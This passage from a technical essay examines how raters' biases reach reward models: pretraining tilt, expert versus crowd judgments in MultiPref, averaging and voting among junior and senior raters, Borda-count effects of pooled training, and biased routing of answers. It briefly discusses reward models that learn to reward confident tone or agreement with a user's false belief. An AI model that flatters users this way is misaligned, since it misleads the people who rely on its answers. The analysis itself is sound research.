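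The objection is right about errors that don't correspond to anything the reward model can detect. If answers with wrong doses are no more fluent or confident than other answers, lay raters who overlook the doses probably won't teach a reward model to favor wrong doses, but they won't teach it to penalize them either. If the wrong answers tend to sound more confident, the raters' mistakes become predictable from tone, and the reward model can learn to reward confidence.

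### Tilt from pretraining

Wu also trained a reward model on comparisons with half of the labels swapped, so the labels contained no information about what raters preferred. The model still tended to give longer answers higher rewards, and did so more than a model trained on the correct labels. Some of a reward model's bias can evidently come from sources other than its raters.

One likely source of a reward model's directional errors is the language model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such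 as "success" and "skills", while those built from Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons from a larger dataset. Even with that many, reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen kept a stronger tilt towards relationships than the Llama or Gemma models.

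A study of one-word answers can't show how large such differences are in a page of medical advice. It does show that a developer who finds a directional error in one reward model can't assume the raters caused it. A better test is to train two reward models from the same language model, each on different raters' judgments of the same answers, and compare them. Any error that comes only from pretraining should then appear in both.

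This comparison could understate the raters' effect if the dataset is small. With too few preference judgments, both reward models would stay close to their shared starting point, even if the two groups of raters had very different biases. Christian and colleagues found that more preference data weakened the starting model's influence.

### An experiment that MultiPref permits

A search found no reward models trained separately on experts' and non-experts' judgments, and so no measurement of whether their errors differ in direction. The closest comparisons involve simpler models, including the classifiers for hate speech and personal attacks. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) cites several comparisons from biomedical text. One found that models performed about as well with crowd workers' labels as with experts', though models that perform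 equally well can still err in opposite directions.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven existing reward models with the survey answers of different demographic groups. The models most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. The survey questions were matters of opinion with no correct answers, and the comparison does not identify whose ratings caused the match.

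MultiPref is a suitable existing dataset. Two raters with a relevant graduate degree and two crowd workers judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers, according to *ResponseRank*. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that they judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and also gave an overall preference. Both groups judged the same answers, so the mix of material can't explain a difference between the groups' judgments.

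In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the combined expert and crowd-worker data in MultiPref, using either the majority's choice or all the individual judgments. They found substantial disagreement on about 39% of pairs. In a sample of these disagreements, they linked 38% to the length of the answers, 20% to formatting and 10% to how technical an answer was. These features, along with reassurance and agreement with a user's false belief, would be sensible places to look for differences between experts and crowd workers.

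The easiest part of the experiment needs no reward model. Suppose 2,000 of the pairs contain exactly one reassuring answer. Each group would have judged these pairs 4,000 times in total, minus any ties. If the judgments were independent, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 2 percentage points between the groups. In the earlier example, lay raters chose the reassuring answer 52% of the time and accurate raters 43%, so the difference would be clear. Researchers couldn't calculate B for each pair, because two judgments per group are too few to estimate the odds (if both raters chose the same answer, the estimated odds would be infinite). They could instead estimate each group's average lean by fitting one statistical model to all the pairs.

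They would then train two reward models from the same language model, one on the experts' judgments and one on the crowd workers'. To measure each model's bias for or against a feature, they could rewrite new answers to add or remove only that feature and record how much the reward changes. These changes might not be comparable between the models, because if the crowd workers are less consistent, all of their model's reward gaps will be smaller, including any caused by bias. One solution is to divide each model's change in reward by its average reward gap on pairs where one answer is plainly better.

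Two reward models can also differ by chance. To find out how much, the researchers could randomly swap the two groups' labels within each pair, train two new models and repeat this several times. The original difference would be convincing only if it were larger than nearly all the differences between the models trained on swapped labels. Repeating the experiment with a second language model would show whether the result depended on pretraining. MultiPref is small by the standards of Christian and colleagues' experiments, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter.

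To learn which group is wrong, researchers would also need questions with known answers, like those Shapira and colleagues used to test for sycophancy. If the crowd workers' reward model gave higher rewards for agreeing that muscle turns into fat, and the experts' model didn't, the crowd workers' model would clearly be wrong. Researchers could then use best-of-N selection from the same candidates to measure how much more often users would receive the wrong answer.

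The experiment couldn't establish that domain knowledge caused the difference, because researchers can't randomly assign graduate degrees. But a developer deciding whom to hire may not need to know the cause, as long as the experts they recruit resemble those in the dataset.

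## Averaging and voting among raters of mixed experience

Suppose junior raters overestimate the danger of a chatbot's answers and senior raters underestimate it. A developer could have both groups judge every answer and pool their judgments before training, hoping the errors cancel. The result depends on the size and sign of each group's error, and on whether the developer averages the judgments or counts votes.

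### Averages

Say a panel scores danger from 0 to 100, and a share w of its members are seniors. Adding up the members' biases and dividing by the number of members gives

pooled bias = w × senior bias + (1 − w) × junior bias

If juniors score 9 points too high and seniors 3 points too low, the pooled bias is zero when the share of seniors, w, is 9 / (9 + 3), or 75%. For example, a panel of three seniors and one junior has biases of −3, −3, −3 and +9, which sum to zero. An even mix scores 3 points too high, so its bias is as large as that of seniors alone but in the opposite direction. If fewer than half the raters are seniors, the pooled bias is larger than that of seniors alone.

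If juniors and seniors both err high, no mix of the two can cancel the bias. In Soper and Albin's pneumonia survey, the median overestimate was 9 for trainees and 4 for attending physicians. With those biases, any mixed panel would have a bias between +4 and +9, and each junior who replaced a senior would increase it.

Adding more raters in the same proportions reduces the noise in the average rating but not its bias. An even mix of juniors at +9 and seniors at −3 has an average bias of +3. If each rater's noise has a variance of 100 (a typical scatter of 10 points), the average of n raters has a mean squared error of 3² + 100/n, which is 34 with four raters and never falls below 9.

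Each answer's panel must also have the right proportion of seniors to juniors. If 75% of a vendor's raters are seniors and the vendor assigns four raters to each answer at random, only about 42% of panels will have exactly three seniors. Fixed quotas would solve that, but they wouldn't correct for a junior bias that varies with the answer. Suppose seniors always score 3 points too low, while juniors score 15 points too high when an answer contains alarming words and 3 points too high otherwise. A panel of three seniors and one junior would then score alarming answers 1.5 points too high and other answers 1.5 points too low. If half of the answers contain alarming words, the average error is zero, but those answers still look 3 points more dangerous than they should compared with the others.

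A developer needs to know both biases to choose the proportion, and could then subtract them from the scores without changing who does the rating.

### Wise crowds

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has an expected squared error no larger than that of one member picked at random. The pick can favor more skilled members. When the correct score is a fixed number, their condition becomes

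pooled bias² + variance of the pooled judgment ≤ average member's (bias² + variance)

This is an easy test to pass. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, set out an identity that holds for any set of judgments of one item:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance of the judgments from their own mean. It can't be negative, so the squared error of a simple average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. Two panels can both be wise crowds by the definition and still differ in how accurate their averages are. Leaving noise aside, the panel with errors of −3, −3, −3 and +9 has an average squared error of 27 and a diversity of 27, so its average has no error. A panel with two errors of +9 and two of +4 has an average squared error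 of 48.5 and a diversity of only 6.25, so its average is still 6.5 points too high.

Davis-Stober and colleagues find that even biased crowds are usually more accurate than individuals, because pooling removes more error from noise than the bias adds. They reanalyzed a sports betting experiment in which participants' predictions were biased. The pooled predictions were not particularly accurate, but they were still better than the individual ones.

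A developer, though, usually chooses between panels. With the pneumonia biases and a noise variance of 100, a single senior has a mean squared error of 16 + 100 = 116. A panel of five juniors and five seniors has 42 + 10 = 52, and a panel of ten seniors has 16 + 10 = 26. The mixed panel's error is less than half that of one senior, but about twice that of ten seniors.

When raters have opposite biases, adding a worse rater can reduce error more than adding a better one. The average of three seniors, each with a bias of −3, has a mean squared error of about 42. Adding a fourth senior would reduce it to 34, but adding a junior with a bias of +9 would reduce it to 25. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude more generally that the best judge to add is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', even if that judge is less skilled.

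Shared noise weakens all of this. If each rater's noise has variance v and any two raters' noise has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n raters is

v × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] / n

Averaging the ratings of a hundred raters reduces an error variance of 100 to 1 if their errors are independent, but only to about 31 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Raters who follow the same guidelines or look up the same misleading web page will tend to make the same mistakes on the same answers.

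Economic forecasts show how much error a group can share. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari analyzed 15,455 sets of forecasts by professional economists, with an average of 35 economists per survey. A randomly chosen forecaster was off by about 22%, and the average forecast by about 20%. If the errors had been unbiased and independent, averaging 35 forecasts should have reduced the error to roughly 4%. Most of the error was evidently common to the whole panel, presumably because the same events surprised everyone. The researchers also argue that errors canceling out can't generally explain why crowds are accurate, since lopsided sets of forecasts were no less accurate than symmetrical ones. That argument is weaker, because a symmetrical set can be centered on the wrong number.

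### Votes

Now suppose the panel votes on whether to flag a harmless answer. Each junior has a 60% chance of flagging it and each senior a 10% chance, independently of the others. One junior is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three juniors 65%, and a majority of eleven about 75%.

A majority vote of two juniors and a senior is wrong 41% of the time. Both juniors wrongly flag the answer in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, which is enough for a majority. In another 48%, exactly one junior flags it, and the senior also flags it in a tenth of those cases, adding 4.8%.

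As a panel grows, the share of members who flag an answer settles near the average member's probability of flagging it. That probability is 60% for juniors and 10% for seniors, so a majority of a large panel will almost always flag the answer if the members are juniors and almost never if they are seniors. Majority voting therefore raises an error rate that is above one half and lowers one that is below it.

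Raters' errors can't cancel out on a harmless answer, because the only possible error is to flag it. The senior just outvotes a junior some of the time. Seniors' opposite error, failing to flag harm, can occur only on harmful answers. Suppose juniors flag 90% of those and seniors flag 40%. The two groups then have the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 1, and differ only in their thresholds for flagging.

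| Panel | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One junior | 60% | 10% |
| Three juniors | 65% | 3% |
| Eleven juniors | 75% | under 0.1% |
| Two juniors, one senior | 41% | 12% |
| One junior, two seniors | 12% | 41% |
| Three seniors | 3% | 65% |
| Five juniors, six seniors | 7% | 15% |

This is the best case for mixing. The mixed panel of eleven does well on both kinds of answer, which neither group can do alone. A very large panel would get nearly everything right with any share of seniors between 20% and 80%, so the mix can be much less precise for voting than for averaging. But the benefit depends on the thresholds lying on opposite sides. If seniors also flagged the harmless answer 55% of the time, every large mixed panel would flag it.

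The developer could get a similar result without seniors by changing the voting rule. If at least nine of eleven juniors must flag an answer for it to count as harmful, the group flags 12% of harmless answers and misses 9% of harmful ones. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested majority and quorum rules of this kind on mammograms. Under both rules, groups of radiologists found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did.

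In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more reliable as it grows if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why later versions require voters to be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The juniors in the example don't meet this requirement. If half of the answers are harmful, one junior is right 65% of the time overall, but a very large panel of juniors is right only about 50% of the time because it flags almost everything.

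Voters can also share misleading evidence. A majority can then be right only about as often as that evidence supports the right answer, however many people vote. An answer that quotes an outdated dosing guideline could mislead both junior and senior raters, and a larger panel would then be more likely to approve it.

### Pooled diagnoses

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) tested majority voting on existing decisions by chiropractors and radiologists who had looked for serious abnormalities in images of the lower spine. In one dataset, 13 readers had each judged the same 300 X-rays, 50 of which showed an abnormality such as a fracture or a tumor. The researchers drew groups of three to nine readers, took majority votes, and measured accuracy with Youden's index, the share of abnormal images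 flagged minus the share of normal images flagged.

Every group the researchers drew beat its average member, but beating its best member was harder. For each possible group of three, the researchers identified the best reader on 70% of the images and compared that reader with the group's vote on the rest. The vote tended to win if the members' indices differed by less than about 0.17 on average. Readers with indices of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 differ by an average of 0.13, so their vote would probably beat the best reader. Readers with indices of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 differ by an average of 0.27, so the best reader would probably do better alone. An earlier study of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses also found that pooling beats the best doctor only when abilities are similar, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*.

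Raters can be similarly accurate but make different errors. The imaginary junior and senior both have a Youden's index (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of 0.3, which is 90% minus 60% for the junior and 40% minus 10% for the senior. Voting among three juniors raises the index only to 0.32, while voting among two juniors and a senior raises it to 0.47. By this measure, the best partner for a rater is someone equally accurate who makes different mistakes.

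*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students rank possible diagnoses. The researchers pooled the ranked lists by weighting first choices 1, second choices 1/2 and third choices 1/3. They counted a list as correct if its top three included the right diagnosis. Individuals were correct on 62.5% of cases and groups of nine on 85.6%.

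Groups of non-specialists even outperformed individual specialists in the specialists' own fields. On 166 such cases, one specialist was correct 66.3% of the time, one non-specialist 63.9%, two non-specialists 77.7% and nine non-specialists 85.5%. The specialists' individual advantage was therefore only 2.4 percentage points. The study didn't compare the groups with equally large groups of specialists, which is the comparison a developer would want. Groups of nine were correct 82.1% of the time without fully qualified physicians and 86.2% without medical students, and neither result differed significantly from that of the full mix.

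These results probably overstate what voting can do for flags and comparisons, because doctors who get a diagnosis wrong can split their votes among many diseases. If 40% of doctors name the right disease and the other 60% split evenly among six wrong ones, the right disease wins with 40% of the vote to 10% for each of the others. On a yes-or-no question, the 60% who are wrong would all give the same answer and outvote the 40% who are right.

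Even with open-ended diagnoses, voting can lower accuracy on hard cases. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of British general practitioners. Choosing the group's most common diagnosis improved accuracy overall. But in the dataset where doctors saw actors playing patients, it lowered accuracy on 5 of 12 cases when the doctors had no computer assistance. Voting generally did worse on cases that individual doctors found harder.

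### Pooled judgments of chatbot answers

There is less evidence from AI feedback, but one study suggests that a mixed panel can err mostly in one direction. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections of those answers, nearly all chosen because the first raters disagreed or GPT-5 had flagged a possible error. In 70% of the comparisons, a first rater had accepted something the expert considered wrong, while in 3% the rater had marked as wrong something the expert accepted.

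The selection of sections explains part of that imbalance. In 424 of the sections, no first rater had flagged an error, so the only mistake they could have made there was to miss one. Even excluding those sections, misses outnumbered false alarms by at least seven to one. The experts also read comments describing the suspected errors and could then revise their judgments, which may have made them more inclined to find errors. If the experts were right, the first raters' varied backgrounds did not produce errors in opposite directions, and no vote among them could have caught an error that nobody flagged.

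Pooling votes can hide a disagreement between crowd workers and experts. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. On 9.2% of these, the two groups chose opposite winners, so pooling all four votes gives a tie, whichever group was right.

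Those reversals don't prove that expertise mattered. If all four raters independently had an 80% chance of choosing the same answer, chance alone would reverse about 11% of such comparisons. The differences largely canceled when Jha added up the results for the six AI models in the dataset. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed each model's win rate by no more than 2.8 percentage points and didn't change their ranking. This canceling doesn't much help a developer who needs the right label for each comparison.

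### Discussion and senior tie-breaking

Raters who talk to each other no longer judge independently, but discussion can supply facts that a vote can't. A senior rater who explains that two cleaning products react only when heated may correct three juniors at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as sharing sources, which gives each person more information but also makes their judgments more alike.

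In a standard model of discussion, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, shows that when some members start out biased, the group generally settles on a mixture of the biased and unbiased opinions, possibly far from the truth. The pooled-bias formula still applies if w is the seniors' share of influence rather than their share of the panel. If three juniors are biased by +9 and one senior by −3, a panel with equal influence is 6 points too high. Giving the senior 90% of the influence makes the panel 1.8 points too low, but raises the variance of its noise from 25 to 81, because the result is mostly one person's opinion.

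Many projects bring in a senior colleague only to settle disagreements. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, two raters discussed their disagreements early in the work, and a senior researcher decided if they couldn't agree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an evaluation of AI on the records of patients with a blood cancer, a senior hematologist saw both raters' answers side by side before deciding. Answers the two raters agreed on became the reference standard without review.

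If the senior judges independently, this procedure gives the same result as a vote among all three, since the senior's vote would matter only when the juniors disagree. In the harmless-answer example, the error rate is again 41%. The senior judges only 48% of the answers, which saves money, but 36 of the 41 percentage points come from answers that both juniors flagged and the senior never saw. If seeing a junior's flag makes the senior flag 30% of the disputed answers instead of 10%, the error rate rises to 50%.

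Some evidence of this kind of influence comes from breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram and another reader or panel settles disagreements. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that second readers sometimes copy the first reader's decision to recall a woman for tests when they can see it. Those cases never reach arbitration, and more healthy women are recalled.

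The amount of influence a tie-breaker has also depends on the team. At a Scottish center studied by Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas (2024), in *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting*, 0.7% of mammograms went to arbitration when the team was experienced and 2.5% when it was less experienced. (The two periods were about five years apart, so other things may have changed.)

Choosing the tie-breaker by seniority is risky. When Blanchard and colleagues had each simulated group adopt the diagnosis of its most experienced member, accuracy generally fell below that of the average individual. Doctors with more years in practice were, if anything, slightly less accurate. A developer would do better to choose tie-breakers by their measured accuracy, hide the earlier judgments from them, and have them also review a random sample of answers on which the juniors agreed. In the example,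 the senior would reject 90% of the juniors' unanimous flags on harmless answers, so even a small sample would reveal the problem.

### Conditions for cancellation

Biases cancel in an average only if the two groups err in opposite directions on the same kind of answer and each group's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its bias. A majority vote is right only if the panel's average chance of flagging is below one half on harmless answers and above one half on harmful ones. Both methods also require raters to be independent enough for their remaining mistakes to average out.

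A developer can check the first condition with answers whose correct scores are known. Suppose one junior and one senior score each of 100 such answers, with the same noise variance of 100 used above. The developer could then estimate each group's bias to within about 2 points. If the estimates were +9 for juniors and −3 for seniors, the ideal share of seniors could plausibly lie between 62% and 88%. A 75% share would probably leave a bias of at most about 1.6 points, roughly half that of seniors alone, if later answers resembled the 100 in the test.

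## Training one reward model on mixed raters

A developer can train the reward model on every individual comparison instead of first settling each disagreement by a vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. Training still combines the judgments of juniors and seniors, and the result can differ from both an average and a majority vote.

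### The average choice and the average gap

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to soothe an eight-month-old's cough. Answer A warmly recommends honey, which can give babies botulism. Answer B recommends fluids and explains when to call a doctor. The raters are 200 juniors who don't know the risk and 100 seniors who are children's nurses. If 75% of the juniors and 2% of the seniors choose A, it gets 150 + 2 = 152 of the 300 votes, or 50.7%.

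The reward gap converges to the log odds of that pooled share, log(152/148) ≈ +0.03, so the reward model gives the honey answer a slightly higher reward.

If the developer had trained a separate reward model for each group, the gaps would have been +1.10 for the juniors and −3.89 for the seniors. The average over all the raters is (2 × 1.10 − 3.89) / 3, or −0.56. A reward model with that gap would favor B, predicting that A wins only 36% of the time.

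The two results differ because a group's share of choices can't fall below zero, while its log odds can fall without limit. The table shows what happens as the seniors become more certain that A is worse.

| Seniors choosing A | Pooled share for A | Gap the reward model learns | Average of the raters' gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.3% | +0.13 | 0 |
| 2% | 50.7% | +0.03 | −0.56 |
| 0.1% | 50.03% | +0.001 | −1.57 |

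The juniors alone give A half of all the votes, so the seniors can't push the gap below zero however consistently they reject A.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an approximation that shows when this matters:

average choice ≈ sigmoid(average gap) + ½ × sigmoid″(average gap) × variance of the gaps

Here sigmoid″ is the second derivative, which has the opposite sign to the average gap. Disagreement between raters therefore tends to pull the pooled choice towards 50%, and the pull is stronger when their gaps are further apart. In the honey example, the formula moves the prediction from 36% to 54%. That overshoots the true 50.7%, because the groups are too far apart for the approximation to be accurate.

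Shirali and colleagues treat the average gap as the natural goal for one model that serves several groups. But a Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently raters choose an answer, and they can be consistent about trivial things, such as preferring an answer without a typo to the same answer with one. The nurses' consistency happens to reflect a serious danger. If almost all the juniors had preferred A for its warm tone, and the nurses had been less consistent, averaging the gaps would have favored the juniors.

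The developer couldn't calculate the average gap from unmarked comparisons anyway. If all 300 raters had been nearly indifferent, each choosing A 50.7% of the time, the data would look the same, but the average gap would be +0.03 instead of −0.56. Shirali and colleagues proved that without some information about who made which comparison, no training method can reliably rank answers by their average reward, however many comparisons it uses.

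An even split can therefore mean that the raters sharply disagree, or that both answers are fine. The second case may be common. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each answer separately, with three participants per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three answers won majority acceptance. (The participants accepted 65% of all answers, so a figure of about 80% would arise even if they had accepted answers at random.)

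### A voting rule inside the training

With more than two answers, the reward model has to fit many comparisons at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it then ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and each candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below them. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

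During training, each win raises an answer's reward and each loss lowers it. Training stops when the reward model predicts as many wins for every answer as that answer actually had. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it also has more predicted wins. The rewards therefore rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

Like the theorem about sycophancy, the proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any reward to any answer, so real reward models may only approximate this ranking. It also assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

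The order of two answers can therefore depend on the other answers in the data. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which gives B's advice in a rambling way, and answer D, which only says to ask a doctor. The juniors, who are still two thirds of the raters, always rank the four A, B, C, D. The seniors always rank them B, C, D, A.

| Answers in the data | Borda count of A | Borda count of B |
|---|---|---|
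| A and B | 67% | 33% |
| A, B and C | 67% | 67% |
| A, B, C and D | 67% | 78% |

Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B in every row, yet the reward model scores B higher in the last row. The seniors rank A below even the poor answers, and the reward model can learn how strongly they object only if the data include those poor answers. A developer who compared only the two most polished answers would lose this information.

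The ranking that a reward model learns from mixed raters can be sensitive to how often each answer is sampled. In an example that Shirali and colleagues constructed, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% of the sampled answers reverses the model's ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data.

Borda count can also favor a compromise that few raters care about. In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others about 50.3% of the time, so it ranks first. If junior raters strongly preferred detail and senior raters strongly preferred brevity, a reward model might favor a length that neither group wanted.

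Raters could also exploit the rule. If the juniors in the cough example pretended to prefer the four answers in the order A, D, C, B, the Borda count of B would fall from 78% to 33%, and A would win with 67%.

Ordinary noise distorts the learned ranking much less than a lean towards reassuring answers does. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average reward if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. A lean towards reassuring answers breaks that condition because the deviation depends on the answer.

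They also tested pooling on real judgments from the HH-RLHF comparisons. In half of these, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half and a third model on both halves, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Harmful answer gets the higher reward | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
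|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy but lost much of the harmlessness model's caution. The two sets of raters had different instructions, and the study didn't compare levels of expertise. Still, if juniors judged mainly by helpfulness and seniors mainly by danger, pooling their ratings might produce a similar compromise.

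### How many lay raters tip the balance

When two groups prefer opposite answers, the pooled preference changes sides at some mix of raters. If a share w of the comparisons comes from lay raters, the break-even point is where

w × lay share + (1 − w) × expert share = 50%

In literary experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues, writers with MFA training and general readers compared human and AI passages. The break-even points in the table are calculated from the individual choices reported in those experiments.

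| AI text | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Lay share at which the pool is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 100% |
| All three prompted models | 27% | 57% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | Any mix favors AI |

Across the prompted models, a dataset with equal numbers of expert and lay comparisons would favor the human text, with only 42% of choices going to the AI text. The dataset would favor the AI text if lay readers supplied more than about 76% of the comparisons, which could easily happen unintentionally because lay raters are cheaper and easier to find. That threshold is rough, since using opposite ends of the published confidence intervals puts it anywhere from about 62% to 85%.

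The share of lay judgments needed before the pool favors AI text also depends on whether the developer takes a vote before training. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's majority verdicts, panels of three experts favored the AI text in 17.3% of pairs, and panels of five lay judges favored it in 56.0%. If each pair went to one type of panel and the reward model learned only the verdicts, lay panels would have to decide about 84% of the pairs before the pool favored AI. Voting makes the experts' preference look more one-sided, so it takes more lay verdicts to outweigh it.

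In this case, averaging the groups' log odds would only raise the break-even share for individual choices from 76% to 77%, because neither group's preference is extreme. The type of pooling mattered much more for the nurses, who almost never chose the honey answer.

AI judges may shift the balance further toward the crowd workers. Jha found that three AI judges all agreed more often with the crowd workers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who used such judges to label extra pairs would strengthen the crowd workers' side, though the developer might think of the judges as neutral. The two groups' majority labels differed on 23.6% of the items in MultiPref and 30.5% in MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons.

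### Sending the hard answers to seniors

Senior raters are expensive, so a developer may sensibly send them only the difficult or dangerous answers and give juniors the rest. But if one group grades more severely than the other, this split can make an otherwise harmless difference bias the reward model toward one kind of answer.

Suppose a user asks about back pain. One answer recommends a prescription painkiller and deserves 7.0 out of 10. The other recommends stretching and deserves 6.5. A filter sends every answer that mentions a prescription drug to a senior rater. Senior raters score everything 1 point too low, and junior raters score everything half a point too high.

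| Answer | Deserved score | Rater | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription painkiller | 7.0 | Senior | 6.0 |
| Stretching | 6.5 | Junior | 7.0 |

If the developer converts these scores into a comparison, the worse answer scores a full point higher. The reward model would learn to give lower scores to answers that mention prescription drugs, even though neither group of raters objects to the drugs, and a language model trained on its rewards could learn to avoid mentioning them.

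The false difference depends on how unequally the developer assigns the two kinds of answer:

false difference = (senior error − junior error) × (seniors' share of drug answers − seniors' share of other answers)

If seniors rate all of the drug answers and none of the others, the false difference is (−1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0), or −1.5 points. If seniors rate 80% of the drug answers and 20% of the others, it is −0.9 points on average. With random assignment, the two shares are equal and the false difference is zero.

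More ratings collected under the same routing would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. Two groups of accurate raters would produce the same scores if the painkiller answer deserved 6.0 and the stretching answer 7.0. When the routing is complete, the developer cannot tell from the scores which explanation is correct.

Routing whole prompts is safer than splitting a prompt's answers between raters. The same senior then judges both answers about back pain, so the senior's severity cancels out when the answers are compared. The reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn the seniors' preferences for medical questions and the juniors' for prompts such as birthday messages. Similar prompts that go to different groups are still a risk. If a question about painkillers for a child goes to seniors and a similar one about an adult goes to juniors, the reward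 model may learn opposite preferences for nearly identical answers.

### Experiments with conflicting raters

Experiments with simulated robots provide evidence that disagreement among raters can damage a single reward model. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on human crowd workers' comparisons of short movement sequences, such as two attempts by a robot to walk. They then used the rewards to train the robots' behavior and measured how well the robots performed their tasks.

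The researchers drew the comparisons from pools of 10, 25, 50 or 100 raters while keeping the total number of comparisons the same. One might expect a larger pool to help, because any one rater's peculiarities would matter less. Instead, the robots' performance fell as the pool grew when a single network learned all the preferences. It hardly changed with a reward model made of four smaller parts, which could specialize in different preferences. (Engineers call these parts "experts", but they have nothing to do with expert raters.)

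With 10 raters, the four-part model and the single network performed about equally well. With 100, the four-part model averaged 84.3 on the walking and hopping tasks, compared with 77.4 for the single network. The four-part model's extra complexity probably doesn't fully explain this gap, since it brought almost no benefit with 10 raters. But the experiment doesn't show whether the raters were biased in different directions or just contradicted themselves, and it didn't compare experienced raters with novices.

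In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues simulated rater errors by reversing a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. At 30%, the single network kept 74% of its original performance and the four-part model kept 88%. The reversals favored no kind of movement, so the test shows how random noise affects the models but provides little evidence about directional errors.

In initial experiments with language reward models, Liu and colleagues, who developed Skywork-Reward-V2, found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the models irrelevant patterns, such as text format. They excluded this finding from their main results because they had not studied it enough. They give no figures and don't say whether the opposite preferences came from different groups of raters.

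When raters are pooled, strong but opposing preferences can cancel out, leaving a mild shared preference as the clearest pattern in the data. Suppose half of the raters choose the more reassuring answer 70% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. The more reassuring answer then wins 50% of the pooled comparisons, so reassurance earns no reward. If both groups also choose the answer with headings 60% of the time, headings raise the reward by 0.41.

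Researchers could check this by adding a third reward model to the MultiPref experiment, alongside the experts' model and the crowd workers' model. It would train on an equal mix of both groups' comparisons, and all three models would train on the same number. If Liu and colleagues' warning applies to raters of mixed expertise, the mixed model should give more weight to headings, relative to substance, than either of the other two.

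## Correcting for the rater

A developer who knows which rater made each judgment can estimate that rater's habits and adjust for them. Each correction method assumes that errors take a particular form and removes only errors of that form.

### Constant severity

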